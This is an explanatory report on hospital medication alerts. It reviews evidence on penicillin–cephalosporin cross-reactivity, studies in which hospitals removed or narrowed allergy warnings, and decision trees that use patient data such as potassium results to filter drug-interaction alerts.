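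Intolerances make up a large share of the entries that trigger alerts. At the Alabama hospital, nausea accounted for 16.3% of the reactions listed in overridden alerts and vomiting for 14.5%, compared with 3.1% for anaphylaxis. Bogus, McGinnis and colleagues (2024), in *Perioperative cefazolin prescribing rates following suppression of alerts for non-IgE-mediated penicillin allergies*, reviewed the charts of 303 surgical patients in Nebraska with a penicillin allergy on record. The recorded reaction was stomach or bowel symptoms for 41 of them and anaphylaxis for 19. Bogus and colleagues add that many alerts default to a severe warning whatever the recorded reaction.

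About 80% of people with an IgE-mediated penicillin allergy lose it after 10 years, according to *Cephalosporin use and patient outcomes following removal of penicillin–cephalosporin cross-reactivity alerts* (Zimmer, Zagari and colleagues, 2026). But the entry stays on the allergy list until someone removes it, and clinicians often leave it there even after testing the patient. *Outcomes from an inpatient beta-lactam allergy guideline* (Blumenthal, Li and colleagues, 2019) covers 1,046 supervised tests at five Massachusetts hospitals, in which patients with a recorded allergy received a small dose of an antibiotic and then a full dose. Only 3.8% of the tests caused an allergic reaction. Staff updated the allergy record after 45% of the tests, usually to add detail, and deleted an entry after only 7%.

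### Where the 10% figure came from

Doctors long believed that about 10% of patients with a penicillin allergy would react to a cephalosporin. CU Anschutz's *Jeffres Publishes in JAMA Surgery Journal* traces doctors' avoidance of cefazolin to research from the 1960s and 1970s that reported a cross-reaction rate of 8%.

Manufacturers made the early cephalosporins from mold, and the drugs may have contained traces of penicillin. Some patients in the old studies may therefore have been reacting to penicillin itself. The German-language allergy societies' *Guideline on diagnostic procedures for suspected hypersensitivity to beta-lactam antibiotics* considers contamination with benzylpenicillin, which lasted until the mid-1980s, the most likely reason for the high cross-reactivity rates in early studies. Chaudhry, Veve and Wagner (2019), in *Cephalosporins*, describe this explanation only as a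 hypothesis held by some experts.

The early studies also had trouble separating cross-reactivity from a general tendency to develop drug allergies. Healio's *Navigating cephalosporin prescribing in patients allergic to penicillin* (2025) notes that patients with a penicillin allergy also react more often to unrelated drugs. Chaudhry and colleagues put the increase at about threefold. A patient who reacts to both penicillin and a cephalosporin may therefore have two separate allergies.

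Other errors lower the estimate of cross-reactivity. The review *Penicillin Allergy and Perioperative Anaphylaxis* notes that most patients in retrospective studies were never truly allergic to penicillin, so their safe use of cephalosporins is little evidence about cross-reactivity. A reliable estimate requires patients with an allergy confirmed by testing.

The 10% figure remained in use after the research behind it had become outdated. Chaudhry and colleagues report that US drug labeling still carried it in 2019. Many record systems had also added the cephalosporin warning to satisfy the federal incentive program for electronic records.

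### Why the side chain matters more than the ring

Penicillins and cephalosporins are both beta-lactams, meaning their molecules contain a four-atom ring called the beta-lactam ring. This ring is joined to a five-atom ring in penicillins and to a six-atom ring in cephalosporins. Each drug also has a side chain, labeled R1, attached to the beta-lactam ring.

Most cross-reactions between beta-lactams involve similar side chains rather than the ring they all share. If the immune system usually recognized the ring, most people with a penicillin allergy would react to every beta-lactam, but the German-language guideline cites a study in which only one of 128 patients with immediate reactions to penicillins was sensitized to all the beta-lactams tested. Ampicillin has the same R1 side chain as cephalexin and cefaclor, and amoxicillin has the same one as cefadroxil. No other beta-lactam approved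 in the United States has cefazolin's side chain. Cephalexin and cefazolin are both first-generation cephalosporins, so a rule based on generation would treat them alike despite their different side chains.

*Penicillin and cephalosporin cross-reactivity* studied patients with immediate allergies to amoxicillin and found that 35% cross-reacted to cefadroxil, but only 1.8% to a cephalosporin with a different R1 side chain. It concluded that the side chain is critical but is not the only factor.

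Picard, Robitaille and colleagues (2019), in *Cross-Reactivity to Cephalosporins and Carbapenems in Penicillin-Allergic Patients*, pooled 21 studies covering 1,269 patients with a confirmed penicillin allergy. They scored how closely each cephalosporin's R1 chain resembled a penicillin's, with 1 meaning identical:

| R1 similarity score | Share of patients who cross-reacted | 95% confidence interval |
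|---|---|---|
| 1 (such as cephalexin and cefadroxil) | 16.45% | 11.07% to 23.75% |
| 0.563 to 0.714 | 5.60% | 3.46% to 8.95% |
| Below 0.4 | 2.11% | 0.98% to 4.46% |

These figures may be too high, as Picard and colleagues acknowledge. Their analysis counted a positive skin test as evidence of cross-reactivity, but some people who test positive can take the drug safely. The conference abstract *Cross-Reactivity of Cephalosporins in Patients with IgE-Mediated Allergy to Penicillins* reports an overall rate of 5.9% among 5,078 patients. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the table, because the overall rate averages drugs with very different side chains.

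Some specialists remain cautious about first-generation cephalosporins. The 2025 review *Drug allergy* suggests avoiding them in penicillin-allergic patients unless skin testing and a test dose are both negative. Cefazolin probably carries some risk too. In the Australian study *Cephalosporin allergy*, 5 patients with a confirmed cefazolin allergy (10.2%) also had positive skin tests to penicillins. Four never took a follow-up dose of penicillin, so the researchers could not distinguish false positives from true cross-reactivity or two separate allergies.

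### The invented patient's risk from cefazolin

The extra risk that the penicillin entry adds is roughly

extra risk = *t* × *c*

where *t* is the chance that the patient is truly allergic to penicillin now, and *c* is the chance that a truly allergic patient would react to cefazolin.

For *t*, Zimmer and colleagues report that fewer than 5% of people with a recorded penicillin allergy have a clinically significant IgE-mediated reaction. Results from the Massachusetts test doses are consistent with this. Of 76 patients with mild histories, such as a rash, who received a penicillin without a prior skin test, 3 reacted (4.0%, 95% confidence interval 0.8% to 11.1%). For *c*, the pooled estimate for dissimilar side chains is 2.11%. With *t* at 5%, the extra risk is 0.05 × 0.0211, or about 0.11% (roughly 1 in 950).

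Both inputs are uncertain. Bogus and colleagues cite studies in which 1% to 10% of people with a reported penicillin reaction were currently allergic. Combining that range with the confidence interval for *c* gives an extra risk of between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 220. Even the higher figure is less than a twentieth of the traditional 10%.

The calculation uses the average risk for people with a penicillin entry. This patient's risk may be lower, because a childhood rash is milder than many recorded reactions and happened long ago. The calculation also leaves out the risk that any patient takes with cefazolin. Chaudhry and colleagues cite two studies of surgical patients in which injected cephalosporins caused minor allergic reactions in 0.07% and 0.28%. By these estimates, a patient with a penicillin entry has about twice the risk of a patient without one.

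Direct observations are broadly consistent with this. NEJM Journal Watch summarizes a meta-analysis of 77 studies that found a cefazolin allergy in 0.6% of patients who reported a penicillin allergy and 3% of those with a confirmed one. *Management of Penicillin Allergy in the Perioperative Setting* gives a figure of 0.1% for surgical patients with an unconfirmed allergy. The rate was higher for the Massachusetts test doses, with 2 reactions among 103 patients with mild penicillin allergy histories (1.9%). But that group included first- and second-generation cephalosporins in general, not just cefazolin, and the confidence interval was wide (0.2% to 6.8%).

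The same method gives very different results for other patients and drugs:

| | Cefazolin | Cephalexin |
|---|---|---|
| Childhood rash, never tested (*t* = 5%) | 0.1% | 0.8% |
| Allergy confirmed by testing (*t* = 100%) | 2.1% | 16.5% |

The risks in the cephalexin column apply if the original drug was a penicillin with the same side chain. The highest risk in the table is about 150 times the lowest, yet a rule that links all penicillins to all cephalosporins produces the same alert in all four cases.

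### What happened when hospitals removed the warning

*Association Between Removal of a Warning Against Cephalosporin Use in Patients* (Macy, McCormick and colleagues, 2021) is the strongest study. Kaiser Permanente, a large health system, removed the warning in Southern California in December 2017 but kept it in Northern California. The researchers compared the year before the removal with the year after in 4.2 million patients across both regions. The controls were northern patients with a penicillin allergy on record and patients in either region without one, and a general change in antibiotic prescribing would have affected them too.

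Three smaller studies compared patients before and after a change to the alert, without a control hospital. Bogus and colleagues studied 6,676 surgical patients at Nebraska Medicine for whom cefazolin was the preferred antibiotic. From April 2022 the hospital showed the alert only if the recorded penicillin reaction was an immediate type, such as hives, throat swelling or anaphylaxis, or one of three severe skin reactions. *Assessing the safety of increased outpatient cephalosporin use* (Schneider, Percival and colleagues, 2025) covered 17,174 outpatients at the University of Iowa, which limited the warning and cut the number of alerts by 92%. Zimmer and colleagues studied 235 people at three hospitals in Rochester, New York, whose records listed serious penicillin reactions, most often anaphylaxis. Those hospitals had removed the alert for every prescriber, nurse and pharmacist, regardless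 of the recorded reaction.

| Study | Cephalosporin use in patients with a penicillin allergy on record | Reactions, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Macy and colleagues | 17.9% to 27.0% of antibiotic courses | New cephalosporin allergy after 1.0% and 0.9% of cephalosporin courses |
| Bogus and colleagues | 49.6% to 74.3% of patients (cefazolin) | Severe allergic reactions in 0.66% and 0.57% of reviewed patients |
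| Schneider and colleagues | Up by 8% | Adverse events in 0.036% and 0.058% |
| Zimmer and colleagues | 27.1% to 66.7% of patients | No recorded allergic reactions to cephalosporins |

The Kaiser comparison makes it likely that the warning itself had been reducing cephalosporin use. In Northern California, use in patients with a penicillin entry rose only from 15.3% to 16.2%. In the south, the odds of receiving a cephalosporin increased by 47% relative to the controls (95% confidence interval 38% to 56%). Southern patients with a penicillin entry then received cephalosporins about as often as those without one, and their use of clindamycin and quinolones, two common substitutes, fell. In Nebraska and Rochester, staff also received education about the change, so the effect of the alert cannot be separated from that of the education.

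This is a large effect for a kind of alert that prescribers in Alabama overrode almost every time. Perhaps prescribers who expect the warning choose another drug from the start, which an override log would not record.

None of the four studies found a significant increase in allergic reactions, but most were too small to detect rare reactions. If none of *n* patients react, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). In Rochester, 78 patients received a cephalosporin after the change, so the true rate could be as high as 3.8%. In Nebraska, about 120 of the patients whose charts the researchers reviewed received cefazolin after the change. One had lip swelling, but it began more than 72 hours after the last dose, and the researchers thought an allergy unlikely. Excluding that case, the upper limit is about 2.5%. These two studies are good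 evidence against a 10% reaction rate but can't rule out a 2% rate.

The Iowa percentages represent roughly three events before the change and five after it, so the data are compatible with a severalfold increase. Even Kaiser had too few patients to study anaphylaxis well. *Removing the EHR warning not to use cephalosporins*, a conference poster on the same change by Macy, Crawford and colleagues (2020), gives rates per course of 0.0019% before and 0.0035% after in Southern California, and 0.0048% before and 0.0064% after in the north. If the denominator is cephalosporin courses, the southern figures represent about one case before and three after.

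The US *Sexually Transmitted Infections Treatment Guidelines, 2021* estimate that cephalosporins cause anaphylaxis in one of every 52,000 people who report a penicillin allergy. At that rate, a study would need more than a million such patients in each group to detect a doubling reliably. But any added anaphylaxis is too rare to matter much compared with the ordinary risks of treatment.

Better patient outcomes are harder to demonstrate. At Kaiser, patients with a penicillin entry had higher rates of several serious infections than other patients, including 23% more infections with *Clostridioides difficile*, a bowel infection that often follows antibiotic treatment. Removing the warning did not measurably reduce these infections, hospital days or deaths, although most confidence intervals included a 10% change in either direction. In Nebraska, the share of reviewed patients receiving vancomycin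 fell from 65.3% to 33.1%, but surgical infections stayed at 1.7%. Vancomycin has its own risks, and four patients had reacted to it before the change. In Rochester, acute kidney injury rose from 4 patients to 10 even though vancomycin use fell, and the researchers could not explain why.

### Warnings worth keeping

Alerts are most clearly worth keeping for patients who have had a severe delayed reaction, such as Stevens-Johnson syndrome, in which the skin blisters and peels away, or DRESS, a drug-induced rash with damage to internal organs. These reactions can be fatal, and the removal studies provide almost no evidence about what happens if such a patient receives a related drug. Cluck, in *Reducing Alert Fatigue, Improving Patient Care*, notes that cephalosporin use did not increase in severe-risk patients, but Rochester's group included five patients with severe histories before the change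 and none after it, so the study could not have detected an increase. Since these histories are rare, keeping the alert for them would add few interruptions.

A shared side chain also justifies a warning, at least after an immediate reaction. Bugs & Drugs advises patients with a true IgE-mediated penicillin allergy to avoid cephalosporins with similar side chains but allows cefazolin. Nebraska's rule filters by the recorded reaction but treats all cephalosporins alike. It would correctly show no alert when the invented patient is prescribed cefazolin. But it would also show no alert if a patient with a rash from ampicillin were prescribed cephalexin, and it would interrupt a cefazolin order for a patient who once had hives from a penicillin. A rule that used both the reaction and the side chain would be more selective.

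A side-chain rule is harder to install. Masud and colleagues explain that widely used commercial systems let hospitals filter allergy alerts by reaction and severity but offer little beyond that. Vague allergy entries are another obstacle. If the list contains only "penicillin", the rule has to allow for the possibility that the drug was ampicillin or amoxicillin. This problem doesn't arise with cefazolin, because its side chain differs from those of the penicillins.

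The right response to past anaphylaxis is less clear when the side chains differ. The three patients in the Massachusetts study who needed epinephrine, the emergency treatment for anaphylaxis, were all receiving cephalosporins and had all previously had a serious reaction to a penicillin. One had just tolerated ceftriaxone before reacting to cefepime, another cephalosporin. Three cases among 809 cephalosporin test doses do not justify a ban, but they support giving such patients a supervised test dose. An alert recommending a test dose would be more useful than a general warning about cross-reactivity.

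A cephalosporin allergy deserves more weight than a penicillin allergy when the order is for a cephalosporin. In the Massachusetts study, patients with a recorded cephalosporin allergy had about three times the odds of an allergic reaction to a test dose. The advice in Children's Minnesota's *Beta Lactam Allergy Guideline* ranges from avoiding all beta-lactams to giving any penicillin or cephalosporin without precautions, depending on the patient's history.

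### Opioids and sulfonamides

Opioids cause more allergy alerts than any other class. They accounted for more than half of the alerts in Alabama and 50.9% of the inpatient alerts in Boston. Nausea and itching are common side effects of opioids and often are not allergic reactions, but once they are on the allergy list they can trigger alerts for other opioids too. Natural opioids such as morphine and synthetic ones such as fentanyl differ enough in structure that cross-reactions between them are unlikely. In earlier work at the Alabama hospital, Masud's coauthors found that 46.4% of all allergy alerts involved either a low-risk pair of opioids or an opioid the patient had already received.

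The sulfonamide rule links antibiotics such as sulfamethoxazole, an ingredient of Bactrim, to drugs with different uses, including the diuretic furosemide and the painkiller celecoxib, because all of them contain a sulfonamide group. Prescribers in Boston outpatient practices overrode 24.5% of alerts for sulfonamide antibiotics but 81.9% of those for other sulfonamides, excluding celecoxib and similar painkillers. A gap this large is hard to explain by alert fatigue alone and suggests that the class is too broad, although overrides alone can't establish that the second group of alerts was wrong.

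### Past tolerance as evidence against an alert

Safe use of a drug since the original reaction is better evidence than any rule about chemical classes. Prescribers already use this evidence. In Boston, they gave "Patient has taken previously without allergic reaction" as the reason for 57% of allergy alert overrides, more than any other reason. When reviewers checked a random sample of 250 overrides against patient charts, they judged more than 96% appropriate.

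Masud and colleagues tested whether software could find this evidence itself. For each of the Alabama hospital's 2023 allergy alerts, they searched the patient's administration records for the drug that had triggered it:

- In 70% of alerts, the patient had received the same drug before.
- In 52%, the patient had received it after the allergy went on the list.
- In 56%, the patient had received it before and went on to receive it again under a later order.

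The 52% figure is the most useful for judging tolerance. A dose given before the allergy entry could be the one that caused the reaction, so suppressing an alert because of it would be dangerous. With a later dose, someone gave the drug despite the entry.

However, the study assumed that patients who had been given a drug tolerated it, without checking whether they had reacted. Some may have had a delayed rash that nobody recorded. Others may have received the drug through desensitization, in which staff give gradually increasing doses to a patient who is truly allergic. The resulting tolerance usually disappears once treatment stops. The study also counted alerts rather than patients, and the number of alerts per patient varied widely, so a few patients with frequent orders could account for much of the total. But the search missed doses given at other hospitals, which would make 52% an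 underestimate.

Masud and colleagues suggest confirming that the patient tolerated an earlier dose before suppressing an alert. Software could look for signs of a reaction after that dose, such as an order for an antihistamine, and language models could search the clinical notes. The researchers would also exclude drugs such as vancomycin from alert suppression, because patients who tolerated it before can still react to it. If doubt remains, the system could display the earlier doses in a notice that doesn't interrupt the order.

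Correcting the allergy list would help more than suppressing individual alerts, because the correction would apply to every later order. Zimmer and colleagues found one patient in Rochester who received a penicillin despite an entry for a serious allergy. The chart showed that the patient had tolerated penicillins before, but nobody had updated the list.

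## How many alerts patient context can remove

An alert can be correct about a drug interaction but irrelevant to the patient. *Clinical–pharmaceutical assessment of medication CDSS alerts* (Bauer, Busse and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happens at Erlangen University Hospital in Germany. Pharmacists rated alerts for 160 recently admitted patients. They first checked each alert's content against product information and standard references. If the content was correct, they used the patient's laboratory results and other drugs to decide whether the alert was relevant. For example, an alert about spironolactone with candesartan, a blood pressure drug, is correct because the combination can raise potassium, but the pharmacists rated it irrelevant if the patient's potassium was normal.

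The software displayed 1,799 alerts, and the pharmacists rated the 609 that it classed as severe, plus 38 about duplicate prescriptions:

| | Alerts | Share of those rated |
|---|---|---|
| Rated by pharmacists | 647 | 100% |
| Right about the drugs | 535 | 82.7% |
| Right about the drugs and relevant to the patient | 105 | 16.2% |

A perfect drug database would have removed only the 112 alerts with wrong content. The other 430 useless alerts were accurate, and removing them would have required information about the patient or the order. For example, alerts about poor kidney function did not account for the prescribed dose, so the software flagged the diabetes drug sitagliptin even when the doctor had already reduced it. The software also warned about calcium with levothyroxine, a thyroid hormone, when the patient was taking them at different times of day.

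These ratings are limited because only pharmacists made them, and the researchers did not measure how well the raters agreed. The pharmacists also rated each patient's alerts only once, in the first few days of the stay, and a patient with normal potassium on the second day may not have it on the sixth. Relevance varied widely between the four departments, from 9.1% to 40.9%. Still, the hospital had customized its software before installing it, so unusually careless settings probably don't explain the result.

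### A decision tree for potassium

The usual way to add patient context is a decision tree, a series of questions that the software answers from the record before deciding what to display. In the earlier notation, the tree adds an input to the severity function:

display = *D*(*S*(*V*(*a*), *V*(*b*), *x*))

Here *x* stands for the facts that the tree reads. For potassium chloride ordered with spironolactone, a short tree might be:

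1. Does the record have a serum potassium result from the past 48 hours? If not, interrupt the prescriber and offer to order the test.
2. Is the result 5.0 mmol/L or higher? If so, interrupt and advise against giving potassium.
3. Is the patient taking 100 mg or more of spironolactone a day? If so, show a notice that doesn't interrupt, with a suggestion to repeat the test the next day.
4. If none of these applies, show nothing.

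The 48-hour and 100 mg limits are invented, but the rest of the example resembles trees that researchers and hospitals have built. The tree by Chou and colleagues uses the same two facts. A Brussels hospital uses a cutoff of 5.0, and a US health system shows its alert when the result is high or missing.

If the invented patient's result of 3.1 mmol/L is from this morning and the spironolactone dose is 25 mg, the tree reaches the fourth step and the prescriber sees no alert. With a result of 5.9, the second step would interrupt the order. If the 3.1 were three weeks old, the first step would prompt the prescriber to order a new test, which is reasonable because the level could have changed a great deal.

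Even this small tree involves debatable choices, such as where to set the potassium cutoff. A patient with a potassium of 4.9 gets no alert and one at 5.0 gets an interruptive alert, although their risks are almost the same. Raising the cutoff would remove more alerts but leave less time to act before the potassium became dangerous.

### Estimates from experts and old records

The weakest evidence on how many alerts such trees could remove comes from expert judgment. Seidling, Klein and colleagues (2014), in *What, if all alerts were specific*, examined 100 critical and frequent interaction alerts and considered whether facts about the order or the patient could make each one less severe or inappropriate. They judged that this was possible for 83:

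| What could lower the severity | Alerts |
|---|---|
| The prescription itself, such as its dose | 13 |
| Other drugs the patient takes | 11 |
| Individual patient data | 36 |
| A combination of these | 23 |

Ten of the other 17 alerts applied to every patient. For the remaining seven, the relevant facts were not usually in the chart or would not have changed the severity. The useful patient data were mainly kidney function, potassium and measured drug levels, so a hospital could refine many alerts by connecting just a few laboratory tests. At least 24 of the alerts needed no patient data beyond the medication list and the order.

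Chou and colleagues object that the study did not evaluate whether the alerts were appropriate. An alert counts toward the 83 if context could lower its severity for some patients, however few. If only 5% of the patients who triggered an alert were low-risk, a decision tree would remove very few instances of it. Lower severity also counts as a success in the estimate, although a less severe alert might still interrupt the prescriber.

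Chou and colleagues went further by running decision trees on the records of real patients. They chose eight drug pairs. Prescribers at an Arizona hospital had overridden the alerts for each pair more than 1,000 times in three months. Four pharmacists who specialized in drug interactions wrote the trees, and every branch ends in one of three recommendations: "avoid combination", "usually avoid combination or minimize risk", or "no special precautions". The researchers applied the trees to hospital stays of at least 24 hours in early 2016. They found 3,020 instances of patients receiving both drugs in a pair, and the trees classified 1,584 (52.4%) as needing no special precautions.

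The average conceals very different results for different pairs. Chou and colleagues describe five of them individually, and the last row for the other three follows by subtraction:

| Drug pair | Instances | No special precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Citalopram with another QT-prolonging drug | 849 | 849 (100%) |
| Fluconazole with an opioid | 282 | 282 (100%) |
| Immunosuppressant with fluconazole | 350 | 37 (10.6%) |
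| Warfarin with an antidepressant | 468 | 4 (0.9%) |
| Epinephrine with a beta-blocker | 176 | 0 |
| Other three pairs, including potassium | 895 | 412 (46%) |

QT-prolonging drugs, such as the antidepressant citalopram, delay the heart's electrical recovery after each beat, which can cause a dangerous rhythm. The top two pairs account for 71% of the filtered alerts. Without them, the trees would have removed 453 of 1,889 alerts, or 24%.

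A tree that removes every alert for a pair has the same effect as switching that alert off. Unlike a disabled alert, the tree could still warn about a high-risk patient, but the Arizona data contained no such patient for citalopram. Missing information may be part of the reason. The citalopram tree uses the QT interval from an electrocardiogram, whereas Chou and colleagues describe the hospital's data as diagnoses, drug orders and laboratory results. If the electrocardiograms were absent, the tree could not have identified patients whose QT interval was already long.

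The warfarin tree, by contrast, classified 368 of the 468 instances (78.6%) as combinations to avoid. The tree uses age, past stomach bleeding and other drugs that promote bleeding, such as aspirin. Most of these patients evidently had enough risk factors to justify the warning, so context can also confirm an alert that prescribers habitually dismiss.

The same fact can also lower the risk in one tree and raise it in another. The invented patient's potassium of 3.1 makes potassium chloride safer, but the citalopram tree counts a potassium below 3.5 as a risk factor, because low potassium makes rhythm disturbances more likely. Software that labeled the patient "low risk" because of the potassium would be wrong about citalopram.

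This simulation is better evidence than the expert estimate because it counts how often real patients met the conditions. However, the researchers assumed that every instance would have produced an interruptive alert, and they did not check whether any patients in the filtered group came to harm. They also selected pairs that seemed suitable for refinement, so the reduction is likely to be larger than it would be for interaction alerts in general.

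### Potassium alerts in live use

At UZ Brussel, a hospital in Brussels, potassium supplements combined with potassium-sparing diuretics caused 72.1% of all interaction alerts from January 2010 to June 2011, and prescribers overrode 85.7% of them. *Evaluation of Context-Specific Alerts for Potassium-Increasing Drug-Drug Interactions* compares the old alerts, which always advised against the combination, with a new system that has three alert levels based on the patient's recent potassium. The highest level advises against the combination, and the middle one tells the prescriber to monitor potassium. The software records the lowest level but doesn't show it to physicians.

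The change moved 92.8% of the alerts to the hidden level. Acceptance rose from 5.7% to 86.5%, but acceptance was defined somewhat differently before and after the change. Under the old system, a prescriber accepted an alert only by not prescribing the combination. Under the new one, measuring the patient's potassium counted as accepting a middle-level alert, and hospital staff often measure potassium anyway. When the researchers counted an old alert as accepted if the patient never received the combination, the earlier acceptance rate was 24.4%, compared with 87.6% after the change.

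The rate of hyperkalemia, an abnormally high potassium level, did not change significantly (odds ratio 1.091, 95% confidence interval 0.172 to 6.919). The interval includes both a large reduction and almost seven times the odds, so this result alone provides little reassurance about safety. The patients before and after the change also differed in kidney function, diabetes and use of other potassium-raising drugs. A stronger reason to think the change was safe is that the hidden alerts were for patients whose recent potassium was below the cutoff.

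A recent result can become outdated within days, however. Suppose the invented patient's potassium rises from 3.1 to 5.2 after three days of supplements. The prescriber placed the order on the first day, so a tree that runs only when someone enters an order would not run again. *Developing strategies for predicting hyperkalemia in potassium-increasing drug-drug interactions* (2016) compared five ways of predicting a potassium of 5.5 or higher in hospital patients taking such combinations. Predictions made at the start of the combination had a positive predictive value of only 3.10%, even with several patient factors included. Continuously monitoring the current potassium raised it to 8.25%, and adding the other patient factors raised it only to 9.34%.

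For this interaction, rechecking one laboratory value helped much more than using additional patient facts at the time of the order. Even with the best method, only about one in eleven warnings concerned a patient who went on to develop hyperkalemia. Some of the other patients may have avoided it because staff noticed the rising potassium and stopped the supplement. If so, that figure understates how useful the warnings would be.

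### The crossover study in numbers

The studies so far covered selected interactions. Wasylewicz, van de Burgt and colleagues (2022), in *Contextualized Drug-Drug Interaction Management Improves Clinical Utility*, tested decision trees on interaction alerts across a hospital's patients, with pharmacy staff as the users. In the first phase, staff worked with basic alerts while the software recorded in the background which contextual alerts it would have shown. In the second phase, the staff saw the contextual alerts and the software recorded the basic ones. The results per 1,000 medication orders were:

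| | Basic alerts | Contextual alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Basic alerts triggered | 220 | 244 |
| Alerts shown to pharmacy staff | 57 | 9.6 |
| Positive predictive value | 2.8% | 41.4% |
| Pharmacy interventions | 1.6 | 4.0 |
| Minutes spent | 37.2 | 13.7 |

The number of alerts shown fell by 83%. At about 1,900 orders a day, this meant about 18 alerts a day instead of 109. Staff spent longer on each alert, about 86 seconds compared with 39, but the time per intervention fell from about 23 minutes to 3.4 minutes.

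The positive predictive value in this study appears to be the share of alerts that led to an intervention, since 2.8% of 57 is 1.6 and 41.4% of 9.6 is 4.0. This share is a reasonable measure of whether an alert was worth a pharmacist's time, but not of prevented harm.

Removing useless alerts explains only part of the improvement. If the trees had kept every alert that led to an intervention in the first phase and nothing else had changed, staff would have made 1.6 interventions from 9.6 alerts, a positive predictive value of about 17%. The actual value was 41.4% because staff intervened two and a half times as often.

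Staff may have overlooked real problems in the first phase because they had to search for them among so many irrelevant alerts. The trees may also have recovered useful alerts that had been hidden, since the software triggered 220 basic alerts per 1,000 orders but showed only 57. A third possibility is that staff trusted the new alerts more and acted on less serious problems. The results can't separate these explanations. The first would be evidence that irrelevant alerts make people miss important ones, while the second would mean that the basic system had been hiding the wrong alerts.

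Wasylewicz and colleagues also report a negative predictive value of 100%, meaning that none of the alerts the contextual system suppressed involved an interaction that counted as relevant. This figure comes from the first phase, when staff were working with the basic alerts. But if relevance depended on a pharmacy intervention, as the positive predictive value suggests, a problem that the trees suppressed and the staff overlooked would not have counted as a miss. In that phase, staff received 57 alerts and made 1.6 interventions per 1,000 orders, compared with 4.0 interventions later. If the patients in the two phases had similar problems, the first-phase staff found only about 40% of those worth acting on.

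The figure is also less impressive than it sounds because so few basic alerts mattered. A system that suppressed all 57 would have correctly suppressed 55.4 of them, giving it a negative predictive value of 97.2% even though it missed every real problem. Sensitivity is a better measure here. It was also 100% when measured against the interventions of the first phase, but that standard has the same weakness.

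This is still the best evidence that patient context can remove most interaction alerts without obvious losses. It comes from routine work and covers a broad range of interactions, and the background recording allowed both systems to be compared on the same orders. The main weakness in its design is that the basic phase always came first, so other changes in staffing or prescribing between the phases could have affected the results.

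### Why these percentages cannot be pooled

It would be tempting to average these results and conclude that context removes about three-quarters of alerts. But each percentage has a different denominator:

| Source | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Seidling and colleagues | Kinds of alert that context could make less severe for some patients | 83% |
| Chou and colleagues | Instances of eight selected drug pairs in old records | 52.4% |
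| *Evaluation of Context-Specific Alerts for Potassium-Increasing Drug-Drug Interactions* | Alerts for one group of interactions | 92.8% |
| Wasylewicz and colleagues | Fall in interaction alerts shown to pharmacy staff | 83% |

The two 83% figures are unrelated. The first counts each kind of alert once, however often it appears, and the second counts individual alerts shown on a screen.

A tree removes a larger share of a hospital's interaction alerts when its interaction is more common there. If potassium alerts still made up 72.1% of Brussels's interaction alerts, removing 92.8% of the potassium alerts would cut the total by 67%. Malone describes a much smaller effect at Northern Lights, a health system with nine hospitals in the northeastern United States. Its alert for potassium chloride with spironolactone appeared only when the patient's potassium was high or missing. This and similar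 laboratory filtering removed 468 alerts in a week, or 3.7% of all interaction alerts.

Northern Lights did greatly reduce interaction alerts overall, from about 17.1 per 100 orders to 1.8 for clinicians, but mostly through simpler changes. Twelve pharmacists reviewed the severity ratings, and the system stopped showing inpatient clinicians anything below the top level. Filtering by inpatient or outpatient setting removed about 43% of interaction alerts in the same week, more than ten times as many as the potassium filter. The pharmacists also raised the potassium chloride and spironolactone pair to the top severity level, which made its alert more forceful, while the filter made it rarer.

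Patient context will remove fewer alerts at a hospital that has already hidden its least important ones than at one that shows everything. Before writing any decision trees, a hospital could count its own alerts by drug pair and review a sample for each pair to see how many patients were at low risk. That would predict the reduction in its alerts better than an average of other hospitals' results.

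### Where hand-written context runs out

Decision trees depend on laboratory results, which are much more common on hospital wards than elsewhere. In the Arizona data, patients averaged about 22 laboratory measurements per visit of 24 hours or more, compared with 2.4 per shorter visit. If a tree shows an alert whenever the result is missing, as at Northern Lights, it will show many alerts in clinics where patients seldom have blood tests. If it treats a missing result as normal, it will show no alert for patients whose potassium nobody has checked. Showing the alert is safer, but it brings back some of the alerts the tree was supposed to remove.

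This choice also matters if the laboratory changes the code for its potassium test, so that every result appears to be missing. A tree that alerts on missing results would soon draw complaints, but one that stays silent when results are missing could fail without anyone noticing, as the amiodarone reminder did.

Another obstacle is that records often list a patient's diagnoses and drugs without connecting them. One branch of Chou and colleagues' epinephrine tree depends on whether the drug is for dentistry, dermatology or plastic surgery, where doctors use it in small local doses. The researchers could not program this branch because their data format did not link a drug to the condition it treats. If a patient had both a skin condition and a severe allergy, the software could not determine which one the epinephrine was for.

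Some relevant facts are only in free text. The invented patient's medication list might still include spironolactone even though a clinic note records that the patient stopped taking it two weeks ago. A tree that uses only the coded list would treat the combination as current. Malone's team designed a prototype editor that would let hospital staff filter alerts by age, weight, laboratory results, ward and other coded data. The editor would make trees easier to write, but they still could not use facts that nobody had coded.

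The evidence for individual branches is often thin as well. Malone's comparison of three drug references found patient factors, such as diagnoses or laboratory values, for only four of 15 high-priority interactions. For most of the rest, someone writing a tree would have to choose the conditions from general knowledge of how the drugs work. *Potentially clinically significant drug-drug interactions in older patients admitted to the hospital* argues that missing evidence on clinical outcomes adds to the excess of alerts and can also discourage doctors from using safe and effective drugs. It also calls for studies of combinations of three or more drugs, which pairwise lookups do not consider.

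Writing the trees takes a lot of work. For each of the eight pairs, the Arizona team searched the literature, documented evidence for every branch, listed the codes for the drugs, diagnoses and tests, and checked the program on invented patients and then on real records. Malone's project ran for almost five years, and its final report lists algorithms for nine interactions or groups of interactions, while the databases contain millions of pairs.

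The task is less hopeless than that comparison makes it look, since a small number of pairs cause a large share of alerts. A hospital could write trees for its 20 most frequent alerts and leave rare pairs to the ordinary lookup, where an occasional false alarm does little harm. It can also send uncertain alerts to someone with time to examine them. Dahmke, Fiumefreddo and colleagues describe a system at the Cantonal Hospital Aarau in Switzerland that sends some alerts directly to the physician and others to a clinical pharmacist for review.

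Getting hospitals to install trees written elsewhere has been difficult. Malone's team made its algorithms freely available and held webinars to promote them, but only two health systems adopted any. At Vanderbilt University Medical Center, a program for interactions with the gout drug colchicine had to go through reviews of security, disaster recovery, licensing and data use. For technical reasons, Northern Lights could not connect the same program to its record system. The pandemic took up much of the staff time hospitals might have spent on such projects. Malone also found that hospitals generally wanted ready-made solutions from their software vendors and worried about who would maintain anything else.

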